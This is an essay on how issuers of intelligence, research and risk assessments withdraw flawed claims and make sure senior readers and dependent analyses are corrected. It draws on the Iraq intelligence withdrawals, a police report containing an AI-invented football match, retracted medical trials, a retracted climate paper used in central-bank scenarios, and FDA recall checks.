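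He also agreed that Dearlove should tell Lord Butler, who was leading the review, before other witnesses gave evidence on 8 June. This addressed the problem Hutton had faced. SIS formally withdrew the reporting on 28 September. Sheinwald confirmed in writing on 11 October that Blair had seen the papers, and Straw told Parliament the next day.

The formal withdrawal still took almost four months, but the warning reached Blair within three days. SIS may not deserve all the credit. The 45-minute claim was famous by then and an official review was examining it, so the problem would have been hard to hide. A less famous error might have been handled like the first one. The episode is useful because it shows that the steps are feasible even with secret material and a very busy reader.

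### Curveball and the warnings that nobody recalls

It is still unclear who in Washington heard the doubts about Curveball before Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003. A foreign intelligence service controlled access to him, and some CIA officers doubted his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. One of them, a division chief, told the Silberman-Robb Commission that he had passed these doubts to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, at a meeting in the days before the speech, and to its director, George Tenet, by telephone late the night before it.

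McLaughlin and Tenet both said they did not recall any such warning. McLaughlin added that if anyone had made the doubts clear to him, he would not have let Powell use the material. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed the doubts to Powell.

Perhaps the division chief gave a clear warning and two overworked men forgot it. Or he may have put it so gently that neither of them noticed it was a warning, or he may have later remembered it as firmer than it was. A dated note of either conversation would have helped to settle this. It might also have made the warning harder to ignore at the time, because anyone who receives a written warning about a source has to do something with it.

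US intelligence agencies were slow to withdraw Curveball's reporting after the war. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts who had investigated his claims in Iraq believed he had made them up, but other analysts and managers at headquarters continued to support him. In January 2004 the agency obtained travel records showing he had been outside Iraq when he claimed to be working on the laboratories. In March the CIA finally questioned him in person. According to the commission, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, he could not explain the discrepancies, and the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reporting.

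The CIA's inspector general gave three reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted the team searching Iraq for weapons to finish its work first. The many inquiries into the Iraq intelligence had left the agency in too much turmoil to make a clear plan. Requests from policymakers were taking up the analysts' time. These are understandable reasons for taking months over a full reassessment, but they don't explain why the agency could not have warned its senior readers in October that its own investigators no longer believed the source.

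Allied governments relying on Curveball also got different advice. On 10 June 2004 SIS told Blair's office that the CIA had already withdrawn some of his reporting, but that it was "premature" to discount all of it. SIS withdrew the reporting on 29 September, after further work failed to resolve the inconsistencies in his story. Blair at least knew in June that the two agencies disagreed, because he had asked about Curveball himself.

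### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

Senior readers can also be the last to know about a mistake inside their own organisation. In October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided to bar supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match at Aston Villa, as West Midlands Police had recommended. On 24 October the force gave the group a written report on the risks, which mentioned Maccabi's previous match against West Ham United, though no such match had taken place.

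The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the mistake came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had turned up in a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to correct this, because the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that nobody had told Guildford this before he gave evidence on 6 January, although someone had already disclosed it within the force. The committee did not say when that happened. It accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs.

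Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* quotes Guildford's letter, in which he said he had "understood and been advised" that a Google search was responsible. This wrong answer was worse than no answer because it gave him a reason to stop asking. He learned the truth while the force was responding to an inspection by Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) reports that Guildford told inspectors the force had not used AI to prepare the report, while another interviewee told them the match was "an AI hallucination".

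The staff who knew may have kept quiet because explaining the mistake meant admitting to a breach of the rules, though this is a guess. According to the Commons debate in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force was considering using AI but had not yet authorised it. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. One allegation is that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

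Guildford also had good reason to check more carefully. On 24 November the policing minister had raised press coverage of the force's intelligence with him (Jones, 2025, *West Midlands Police MTA*). MPs asked him about AI a week later, five weeks before the second hearing. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He could have asked to see the search that produced the match, which would have been more reliable than a colleague's assurance.

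His letter corrected the record for MPs, and Cooke wrote to the home secretary on 14 January with a list of inaccuracies in the police report. The police had written that report for the advisory group, but Cooke mentioned no correction to the group in his letter. The match was long over by January, but a correction could still have mattered if the group ever had to assess another visit by the same club.

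The invented match did not cause the original ban, because it first appeared in the written report eight days later. But the group had that report when it reconsidered the ban. The committee found that an earlier police letter, sent on 10 October, contained some questionable information from an AI search, so AI may have played some part.

### Keeping a record of what people say

An issuer can't correct a spoken briefing if it doesn't know who was in the room. Even when someone takes minutes, accounts can differ. Guildford told the inspectorate that on 8 October, at the end of a meeting about something else, he informed the home secretary that his force had recommended giving Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The minutes record only that a ban was under consideration. In another case, an officer made handwritten notes of a video call with Dutch police, turned them into an email and threw the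 notes away. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

The person who gives a briefing should add a line to a log on the same day. The ministry's official might write: "4 April, car to the subsidy launch. Told the minister that independent tests suggest about six fires a year. Source: assessment 417." When the institute withdraws assessment 417, the official can find the entry by searching for that number. Ministers may worry that such notes will embarrass them later, but the log only has to record what the official told them and can omit their replies.

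### Using the same channel and rank

Private offices have to filter papers because no minister could read them all. They judge a paper's importance partly by who sent it and how. Everyone at No. 10 could tell from Dearlove's personal briefing that the new source mattered. If SIS had notified No. 10 of the withdrawal in a routine memorandum from a more junior officer, the withdrawal would have seemed unimportant.

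If an agency head presented the original assessment in person, they should also present the withdrawal in person. If the original came in a printed briefing, a printed notice in the same series is usually enough. A written notice should follow any spoken warning, so that the reader's staff can correct their own papers.

Another SIS officer, SIS3, told the Iraq Inquiry that when senior people "reach down into the machinery" they cut out the operational chain of command and its expertise. This can also make withdrawals harder, because the officers who send the notice may know who received the written report but not whom their chief told about it. Dearlove could easily have prevented this problem by giving them Blair's name.

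### Naming a person to deliver the notice

People often soften news of a fault when they report it to more senior readers. SIS knew in February 2003 that its source had been lying, but by April its letter to Scarlett referred to "the later behaviour of our source" and said there was still no reason to dismiss the material. In June 2004 SIS described the new doubts about the 45-minute claim as a "snag". Straw called this "a very major understatement" and wrote that the news seemed to "drive a coach and horses" through the claim.

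To prevent this, the issuer should choose one person to deliver the notice and give that person the exact wording. The official at the ministry could say: "In April I told you to expect about six fires a year. The institute has withdrawn that figure, and nobody knows the true one. Please leave it out of Thursday's speech." This takes fifteen seconds to say and leaves out the ovens, which the minister can ask about.

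The rule about rank creates a difficulty because the person who gave the original briefing may be the one most embarrassed by the withdrawal. Dearlove, for example, would have had to tell Blair that SIS had oversold its source. I would still keep the rule, because a private office can more easily set aside a message from a stranger.

The issuer should have a second person, such as the institute's head of quality, check within a day or two that the conversation with the senior reader has taken place. If it hasn't, the second person should deliver the notice.

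The same person should write to any court, committee or public inquiry examining the subject. Witnesses can't be relied on to do this, since each may think the withdrawal falls outside the questions they have to answer. Dearlove's early briefing of Lord Butler in 2004 is a good model because it came before other witnesses had committed themselves to evidence based on the old reporting.

### Asking the reader to acknowledge it

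A receipt from a private office proves only that the office has the notice. Hoon's office could have supplied one in July 2003. Sheinwald's letter of October 2004 was more useful because it confirmed that Blair himself had seen the papers.

An acknowledgement is more useful if it includes what the reader will now do differently. For example, "The minister will stop using the figure of six fires a year and has asked for advice on the subsidy" shows that she understood the notice, while "The minister has seen your notice" does not. Her private secretary can write the acknowledgement, but only after speaking to her.

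### Telling successors and predecessors

People in senior posts move often, and a withdrawal can take years. Of the officials who handled the Iraq intelligence in 2002, Blair's foreign policy adviser left that post in August 2003, the head of the JIC's drafting staff had a successor by November, and Scarlett had replaced Dearlove as head of SIS by October 2004. Officials can also lose access to the paper quickly. In April 2003, only seven months after the first report, Scarlett had to call SIS and ask for a copy because he no longer had access to the original.

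If the energy minister has changed jobs since the subsidy launch, the institute needs to reach both the new minister, who is responsible for the subsidy, and the old one, who still remembers the six fires and may repeat the figure in an interview or to a parliamentary committee. Each departing minister's office should leave the next minister a list of open warnings and recent withdrawals. If a former minister no longer has access to secret material, the issuer can still tell them which of their public statements is no longer supported.

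### When a senior reader needs to hear in person

The obvious objection is that senior readers would get too many notices. If a minister has to acknowledge every corrected footnote, she will soon sign the forms without reading them, including the important ones. SIS4 was right that most withdrawals don't warrant a minister's attention.

Probably only a few withdrawals need a personal message to a minister, though. SIS withdrew three streams of pre-war reporting on Iraq in 14 months, two of them on consecutive days, and Blair could have handled a personal message about each. One message can also cover several documents. Analysts may need a separate notice for each of Curveball's reports, but a minister needs to be told only once that he was unreliable.

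A senior reader should hear about a withdrawal in person if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Someone briefed the reader on the withdrawn claim in person.
- The reader has repeated the claim in public or in evidence, or is about to.
- A decision for which the reader is responsible still depends on the claim.

Everything else, including revisions that don't change the conclusion, can go to the private office as usual, perhaps with a monthly list for the senior reader to skim.

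Suppose the energy ministry receives 80 notices a year and 60 of them are minor revisions. If three of the remaining 20 meet a condition, and each takes ten minutes to explain, the minister spends half an hour a year on them.

Blair met the first condition because Dearlove had briefed him. Powell met the second in February 2003, when he was about to repeat Curveball's claims to the Security Council, and Guildford met it each time he was about to appear before MPs. Brown's case is less clear. His private secretary had received the second SIS report, but the Iraq Inquiry's account does not show that Brown used it himself. An ordinary notice to his office would probably have been enough, but SIS did not send one.

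Applying the test takes both the institute, which knows what went wrong with the assessment, and the private office, which knows what its minister has said and signed. The institute's notice should therefore list the three conditions and ask the office to check them. If either body thinks a condition holds, the minister should be told. The deadline for telling her depends on her diary. If she is due to speak about batteries on Thursday, for example, she needs to know by Wednesday, even if the institute would prefer to finish its paperwork first.

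Serious doubts should follow the same route when the reader is about to act in a way that is hard to undo. According to the Iraq Inquiry, SIS had a responsibility to tell key recipients in good time when doubts arose about important sources, as well as when it withdrew their intelligence. In February 2003, SIS could have told Blair that its source had been lying, with the caveats that it had not yet spoken to the sub-source and that some of the material could still be true.

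## Correcting the reports and decisions built on the assessment

Suppose the minister now knows that nobody can vouch for the figure of six fires a year. The ministry still has a briefing that contains the figure, a subsidy that depends partly on it and a regulator that has quoted it. The institute can't correct any of these. Anyone who used the figure in an analysis has to redo the analysis without it, and anyone who based a decision on the figure may have to reconsider.

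### Repeating the analysis

The first rerun should leave out the withdrawn input and change nothing else. If the ministry official also updates the price of solar panels, and the case for the subsidy weakens, nobody will know which change was responsible. New prices can go into a second rerun, along with any replacement for the withdrawn figure.

The authors should also check whether their other inputs come from the withdrawn assessment, as the maker's brochure does. Before they see the result, they should write down how large a change would matter to their readers, because afterwards it will be easy to call the change small.

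| Result | What the remaining evidence supports | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The same conclusion, about as strongly | The fire brigade's survey is enough to justify the hallway guidance. |
| Changed | A different conclusion, or the same one with a materially different number or level of confidence | The survey justifies batteries in hallways with two exits, but not in others. |
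| Unsupported | No conclusion either way | The insurer has no data from which to set a premium. |

An insurer with no fire data is only guessing, and should say so. Authors should not call the third result "unchanged" just because nothing contradicts the old claim.

### How one trial can reverse a result

A meta-analysis combines several studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a review pools four trials of a drug that doctors give before surgery to prevent deaths. The risk ratio is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it, so a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate with the drug. Statisticians pool the logarithms of these ratios and weight each trial by 1 divided by the square of its standard error.

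| Trial | Risk ratio | Logarithm | Standard error | Weight | Weight × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 25 | 6.25 |
| C | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.52 | −0.65 | 0.10 | 100 | −65 |

The last column adds up to −36.25 and the weights to 250, so the pooled logarithm is −0.145, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.87. The standard error is 1/√250, or 0.063, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.98. The review's conclusion is that the drug prevents deaths.

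A journal then retracts trial D because its data were invented. Without trial D, the last column adds up to 28.75 and the weights to 150, so the pooled logarithm is 0.192 and the risk ratio is 1.21, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.42. If 20 in every 1,000 patients die without the drug, the original review implied about 17 deaths per 1,000 with the drug, and the rerun implies about 24.

If trials A and C had also come from the discredited team, only B would remain. Its risk ratio is 1.28, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.90, which is compatible with modest benefit or serious harm. The result would be "unsupported", and it would be wrong to tell surgeons that the drug kills people.

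D disagreed sharply with every other trial in the original table, which was a warning sign. The method above assumes that all four trials measure the same true effect. A common alternative, the random-effects model, lets the effect vary between trials. With D included, it gives a risk ratio of 0.96 with an interval of 0.58 to 1.60, so a reviewer who had used it would have called the evidence inconclusive from the start. The rerun should use the original method first, so that readers can see how removing D changed the result, but if the answer depends on the choice of method, authors should say so.

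The onward notice can be short: "Our review said that this drug prevents deaths in surgery. We have removed a trial with invented data. The remaining three trials suggest that the drug causes deaths. Please do not rely on our review to start patients on it." American intelligence agencies have to send such notices under Memorandum 200 (01), but most authors have no comparable duty. A notice is useful even when the result is unchanged, because readers who hear about the retraction elsewhere will otherwise wonder whether anyone has checked the result.

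### How often the answer changes

Chang Xu and colleagues measured how retracted trials affect systematic reviews across medicine in the VITALITY study, which the *BMJ* published in 2025. They took 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database and searched for systematic reviews that had pooled them. They found 847 reviews containing 3,902 meta-analyses that they could reproduce, and recalculated each meta-analysis without the retracted trials.

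The direction of the pooled effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and both changed in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses that pooled few trials were more likely to change in these ways.

So most results survived, at least by these tests. That is a good reason to do the rerun before announcing that a review is worthless. The rerun is still needed, because nobody can tell without it which reviews are in the minority whose results change. A change in significance can also be trivial, for instance when the upper end of an interval moves from just below 1 to just above it. Some of the removed data may even have been accurate, because the team included trials that journals had retracted for any reason.

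The team then checked clinical guidelines and found that 157 had used evidence from 68 reviews with distorted conclusions. As with the citations of the glyphosate review, this count doesn't show how many of the guidelines gave bad advice. Each guideline committee has to redo its own reasoning to find out.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

One European guideline shows how long such corrections can take. Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and doctors hoped that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks. Much of the favourable evidence came from the DECREASE trials, which Don Poldermans led at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology recommended beta-blockers for patients with known heart disease and for those having high-risk surgery. Poldermans chaired the committee that wrote the guideline.

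The committee already had reason for doubt. The POISE trial of 8,351 patients had reported in 2008 that the beta-blocker metoprolol reduced heart attacks but raised deaths from 2.3% to 3.1%. Defenders of the treatment replied that POISE used a high dose started only hours before surgery, whereas the DECREASE teams used low doses and started earlier.

Erasmus dismissed Poldermans in November 2011, citing failings that included fictitious data and missing patient consent. He admitted carelessness but denied deliberate fraud. The guideline stayed in force after his dismissal.

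In July 2013 Sonia Bouri and colleagues published a rerun of the analysis in the journal *Heart*. They left out the DECREASE trials and pooled the remaining nine, which had 10,529 patients. Starting a beta-blocker before surgery increased deaths within 30 days by 27%. It reduced non-fatal heart attacks by 27% but increased strokes by 73%. The rerun therefore changed the conclusion about deaths but not the one about heart attacks.

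The new result came mostly from POISE, so the argument about dose and timing remained. Duminda Wijeysundera and colleagues dealt with this well in an American evidence review in 2014. They concluded that starting the drug within a day of surgery prevents heart attacks but increases strokes and deaths. Without the DECREASE trials, they had too little evidence to judge an earlier start. The guideline's advice was therefore wrong for patients who started the drug within a day of surgery and unsupported for those who started earlier.

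Within days of Bouri's paper, the European society and its American counterparts said that doctors should not start beta-blockers routinely before surgery but decide case by case. The full European revision came in August 2014, 33 months after the dismissal, and weakened the recommendation to say that doctors "may" consider the drugs for some patients. Since Bouri's team worked from published trials, the committee could probably have done the same calculation within weeks of the dismissal and warned doctors then.

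Nobody knows how many patients the delay harmed. In January 2014, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, two of the London cardiologists involved in the rerun, estimated in the *European Heart Journal* that the guideline might have caused up to 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal soon took the article down, and its editors said it should have been peer reviewed first.

Any such estimate multiplies the number of operations by the death rate, the increase in risk and the share of patients who received the drug because of the guideline. That share was largely a guess, since doctors often ignore guidelines and some had already been prescribing beta-blockers. The increase in risk was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 60%, which alone would let the total vary by a factor of 60. The estimate isn't a count of deaths, but it is a useful sign that the harm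 could have been very large.

### Two flaws in a climate paper

A central bank that uses a climate scenario is further from the evidence than a guideline committee, which can look up the trials behind its advice. The bank takes its figures from a model, and the model's builders took a formula from a paper.

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used historical data to estimate how temperature and rainfall had affected growth in regions within countries, and projected those effects forward. They found that average income would be 19% lower within 26 years than without the effects of climate change. Press coverage put the cost at $38 trillion a year by 2049. Other papers had cited the paper 168 times by the time it was retracted, according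 to Retraction Watch (2025).

The first flaw was in the data for Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–99 used market exchange rates when they should have used rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source. Where the two series met, the Uzbek economy appeared to make an enormous jump, and the statistical model was fitted as if weather could explain it. In August 2025, the economists Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that Uzbekistan had a disproportionate influence on the worldwide result.

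The second flaw made the result look more certain than it was. Schötz (2025) argued in *Matters Arising* that the paper had ignored correlations between regions. Neighbouring regions share weather, banks and governments, so their economies tend to rise and fall together. Data from 20 of them therefore provide less information than data from 20 unrelated regions.

Suppose a study has 1,000 regions, 20 in each of 50 countries, and any two regions in the same country have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, times what it would be if the regions were independent. The margin of error is therefore √6.7, or about 2.6, times as wide.

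The Potsdam authors corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources and added a control for long-term trends. These changes lowered the central estimate from 19% to 17%. The authors also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, which widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%.

The wider range may matter more than the small change in the central estimate, which PIK stresses. In climate science, "likely" normally means a two-in-three chance. If that is the meaning here and the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, a 95% range would extend about twice as far from the centre as the "likely" range. The lowest loss in the original 95% range would then have been about 3%, whereas the revised range would include zero.

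Schötz, who also has a post at PIK, told Retraction Watch that the revision didn't resolve his objection that distant regions can move together because they belong to the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations "decayed with distance". If Schötz is right, the true range is wider still.

The projections for 2100 were more fragile. The original paper implied a loss of 62% of world output, about three times the loss found in earlier studies. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy researcher at the American Enterprise Institute and a frequent critic of research on climate damages, emphasises this part of the first critique. He writes in *Too Big to Fail* that correcting the Uzbek data reduces the damages in 2100 by about two-thirds and makes them statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't contradict the 17% figure, which is for mid-century and comes from a model with several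 other changes. But read alone, the two figures give very different impressions of how serious the error was.

*Nature* decided that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the oversight and says the authors will submit a new version for peer review. In a statement to journalists quoted by PIK (2025), they broadly agreed with the critiques but maintained that climate change does substantial economic damage, which outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy.

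### The notices to central banks

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of 147 central banks and supervisors that publishes scenarios for judging climate risk. A bank can use them to ask, for example, how its mortgages would fare in a world 3°C warmer. The fifth version of its long-term scenarios, Phase V, came out in November 2024. NGFS (2024) announced that it had adopted the Potsdam paper's "damage function", the formula that turns warming into lost output. Projected losses of GDP in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15%.

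Between August and December 2025 the network told its users about the problem in three stages.

| Date | What had happened | What the network told users |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Both critiques had appeared. | The paper had received critiques, and the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". |
| November 2025 | The authors were discussing the paper with *Nature*. | Users should be aware of the debate when they interpret physical risk, and a footnote listed the affected outputs. |
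| 3 December 2025 | *Nature* retracted the paper. | Users should be aware of the retraction, and a new method would follow at the end of 2026. |

The August notice from the NGFS was prompt, but it repeated the authors' own view of a revision that nobody had peer-reviewed. It also didn't say which numbers were in doubt. A risk manager who read it would probably have carried on as before.

The November notice was much better. It appears at the start of *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) and drops the claim about limited impacts. Its footnote lists the outputs that depend on the paper, including all the "physical" and "combined" results from NiGEM (the network's macroeconomic model) and the downscaled GDP losses labelled "Kotz-Wenz". Results that cover only the transition to cleaner energy are unaffected, as are all earlier phases. A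 bank can use this list to search its own spreadsheets for the affected variables. The NGFS (2025) also gave proper onward notice by putting the same warning in its guide for supervisors.

However, the November text includes a warning that damages might be more severe than the scenarios suggest, for instance because of tipping points, but no warning that the scenarios might overstate damages, which was the point of the first critique.

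The NGFS (2025) responded promptly, publishing its statement on 3 December, the day of the retraction. It explained both critiques and announced an independent scientific advisory committee, but it did not withdraw the affected outputs, provide a corrected set or tell users what to use instead. The warning that "users should be aware" alerted risk managers to a problem but left them with the same figures.

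The network could instead have told users to go back to the Phase IV losses until the new method was ready, though Phase IV covers fewer kinds of weather. Or it could have published results from both formulas, so that each user, such as a bank, could see whether its conclusions depended on the choice and classify its own result. Either option would have meant rerunning the analysis.

The warning was also missing from the NGFS page for downloading the Phase V data. In April 2026, more than four months after the retraction, that page still carried the August notice, including the remark about limited impacts. Someone who went straight to the data would have learned that the paper had been criticized but not that it had been retracted.

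The next long-term scenarios are due at the end of 2026. In the meantime, the NGFS (2026) published work in July that takes its estimates for droughts, heatwaves, floods and cyclones from Phase IV. Phase V had kept those estimates, so they never depended on the retracted paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, and using them is not a retreat from it.

### Who used the figures

Central banks seem to have had little time to build Phase V into their formal stress tests. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada as using Phase II, the Monetary Authority of Singapore as using Phase III, and the authorities in Hong Kong and Japan as using Phase IV. The retraction does not require any of these tests to be rerun. The list does not cover later exercises or commercial banks' use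 of the data.

Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), used Phase V in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), published on 8 July 2025, a month before the critiques. The report projected that if warming stays just below 3°C this century, climate damage will make British GDP 7.8% lower in 2073–74 than it would otherwise be. This was 3 percentage points worse than the OBR's estimate from the previous year, which used Phase IV. The OBR attributed the increase to two features of the new formula, both of which came from the retracted paper. The formula took account of rainfall and variable temperatures, and it let the damage from a shock last for up to ten years.

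The second is also contentious. Pielke cites a critique by Greg Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. Hopper argues that these delayed effects drive most of the projected damage, and objects that they don't fade over time. The institute has an interest in lighter climate rules, but anyone can check his claim against the paper's estimates.

The OBR had already done the calculation with Phase IV, so it could use those earlier results in place of a rerun. In the scenario where warming stays below 3°C, the loss falls from 7.8% back to about 4.8%. In the scenario where warming stays below 2°C, it falls from 3.2% to about 3.0%, which most readers would call unchanged. The comparison is approximate because other details may have differed between the two reports, but it shows that the OBR should look first at the below-3°C scenario.

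The OBR also deserves some credit for caution. It explored a range of damage estimates and noted that the NGFS's global figures were in line with other recent work. Its broad conclusion that climate damage threatens the public finances doesn't depend on one paper.

Readers of the OBR's report could still easily miss the problem. A year after publication, the OBR's web page gave the 7.8% figure without a note about the retraction beside it. *Risks around the estimates of climate damage costs*, an extract from the same report, cites the paper directly in a footnote and also carried no notice in August 2026. The OBR published a newer edition, *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), in July 2026, but this doesn't warn people who open the old one.

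The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a less clear case. *The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century*, a CBO working paper by Shirley and Swanson (2025), combined several studies and projected that rising temperatures would lower American GDP in 2100 by 4% on average, with a 5% chance of a loss of 21% or more. Its bibliography lists both the retracted paper and the Phase V data. But Shirley and Swanson may have cited the retracted paper without using its numbers, and if they used Phase V only for temperatures, they took nothing from the damage function. The CBO should settle this by checking the working paper against the appendix that lists its input data.

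Shirley and Swanson recalculated their results with each study left out in turn, which would make a correction easy. If an author does this before publication and a study is later retracted, the result without that study is already on file. The recalculation takes little effort when a computer does the arithmetic, and it lets readers see from the start which studies the conclusion depends on.

### Whether a caution was enough

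Critics thought everyone had been too slow and too gentle. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Pielke (2025) called the retraction long overdue and said *Nature* had known of fatal flaws for more than 18 months. If he is right, a notice asking central banks to "be aware" of a debate was far too weak.

The network's main defence is that its scenarios illustrate "plausible pathways" and are not forecasts, and that users are responsible for their own risk management. This defence has some merit, because a bank can usefully test whether it would survive a severe loss by assuming one, even if nobody can say how likely the loss is.

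But the network presented the new formula as the latest scientific evidence, and the OBR used the output to estimate Britain's future GDP. An assumption that a bank picks for a stress test doesn't need support from a paper in *Nature*. But if the network used the paper to make a 15% loss plausible, users needed to know that the paper no longer supported that figure. The defence works for only some uses of Phase V, so the network should have said which were still reasonable.

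The other reply is that the evidence for large damages doesn't depend on this paper. *Climate economics isn't broken*, from the EDHEC Climate Institute at a French business school, notes that the paper's revised losses were very similar to the originals, and objects that people have used the retraction to discredit climate economics in general. The first critique partly supports this reply. It found that without the Uzbek data, the estimate agrees closely with earlier research, which still found serious damage, but only about a third of the paper's original estimate for 2100.

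Newer work may push the figures up again. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a 2026 report by three scientific networks, which says that the economic damage from carbon emissions could be up to four times higher than earlier estimates. The report isn't fully independent of PIK, which produced the retracted paper, because PIK's director, Johan Rockström, sat on the report's editorial board. The report draws on evidence from January 2025 onwards, which excludes the retracted paper but not later studies that might have relied on it. A central bank that wants to use the report in place of Kotz should check for such studies first.

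None of this would excuse leaving the old numbers unmarked. Other evidence might support an estimated loss of 15%, but then the user should cite that evidence and use whatever number it gives.

### Reopening a decision

Decision-makers should review a decision if the corrected analysis would not have met the standard they applied at the time. Suppose the energy minister had said she would subsidise the batteries only if her engineers were at least 90% confident that the batteries were safe enough. The withdrawal lowered the engineers' confidence from 97% back to 60%, so she has to reopen the subsidy decision. If her standard had been 50%, the ministry would only need to record that the decision still stands.

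The official who wrote the briefing shouldn't make this judgement alone. They can report that the case has weakened, but only the minister can decide how much risk to accept in return for cheaper solar storage. Similarly, the OBR doesn't set taxes or build flood defences, but the Treasury has to respond formally to its reports, so the Treasury is an obvious first recipient for any correction.

It helps to separate actions already taken from those still planned. The ministry can pause new installations within a day, with little harm if the pause proves unnecessary. The batteries already in hallways need more thought, because removing them is expensive and technicians may cause some fires while disconnecting and carrying thousands of them.

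The European cardiologists faced the same asymmetry in 2014. They no longer advised doctors to start most patients on beta-blockers before surgery, but they told patients already taking them to continue, since stopping suddenly can be dangerous. A hospital that took every patient off the drug because the evidence for it was unreliable would have harmed some of them.

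## Checking that the notice arrived and was acted on

The institute's notice asked for replies by 14 June. Suppose that by then the institute has heard from four of the five bodies that relied on the assessment. The ministry's mail system has sent an automatic receipt, and the insurer has written "Noted, thank you". The battery's maker says that two of its brochures quote the withdrawn fire rate. The regulator has sent its revised guidance on hallways. The housing association has not replied.

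The institute could report that 80% of relying bodies have responded, but only the regulator has shown that it changed anything.

| What the issuer needs to know | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did we send the notice? | A log entry with the recipient's name and the date | A decision to notify "all recipients" |
| Did the right person receive it? | A reply from that person | An automatic receipt or a courier's signature |
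| Did they understand it? | Their own account of what they can no longer rely on | "Noted" |
| Did they act on it? | The corrected document or the new decision | A promise to correct it |

Even the log is worth checking again, since anyone who checked SIS's log would have seen that its July 2003 memorandum never went to No. 10. The corrected document is the best evidence to request, because all four questions can usually be answered from it. The regulator could hardly have rewritten its guidance without receiving and understanding the notice.

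### How the FDA checks product recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, medicines and medical devices, has the most developed system of this kind. A company that recalls a medicine has usually sold it to wholesalers, who sold it to pharmacies, who sold it to patients. Like the institute, the company knows its own customers but not its customers' customers.

Under the FDA's recall rules (title 21, Part 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations), a company starts by writing a strategy that specifies the recall's depth, whether to warn the public and how thoroughly to check the result. The depth is the furthest point in the distribution chain that the recall must reach, which may be wholesalers, shops or consumers. According to the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), it depends on how hazardous the product is and how widely the company distributed it.

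Customers who resold the product then notify their own customers. The *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025) from AFDO, an association of American food and drug officials, calls this a *sub-recall*, which is close to an onward notice. The term applies only if the customer left the product unchanged. If a bakery has turned recalled flour into biscuits, its customers need a notice about the biscuits, just as readers of the ministry's briefing need one about the six fires.

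The company must then carry out effectiveness checks. The Code of Federal Regulations allows it to do these by visit, telephone call, letter or a mixture. The company ordinarily does the checks, and the FDA helps where necessary.

The strategy also sets the level of checking. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the five levels:

- **Level A:** the company contacts every recipient.
- **Level B:** it contacts more than 10% but not all, with the share decided case by case.
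- **Level C:** it contacts 10%.
- **Level D:** it contacts 2%.
- **Level E:** it makes no checks.

During the recall, the company sends the FDA status reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these reports state separately how many customers the company notified, how many responded and how many didn't, along with the results of the effectiveness checks. The FDA can ask for the names of those who didn't respond. An issuer could easily copy this format for a withdrawal, which would make a claim like the institute's 80% much harder to defend.

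In its guidance, the FDA also advises companies to address the notice to a named recall contact at each customer, because this is faster and the letter is less likely to go astray. The company should also say in advance what it will do about customers who don't respond and distributors that have gone out of business. For a risk assessment, the equivalent of a defunct distributor might be a committee that used the assessment in its final report and then disbanded, in which case someone still has to tell the report's readers.

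Sometimes a company can't check at all. The FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* gives the example of a recall that extends to consumers. A shop that sold yoghurt for cash has no list of buyers to telephone, and a public warning may be the only option. An institute whose figure has appeared in newspapers likewise has no list of the people who read it.

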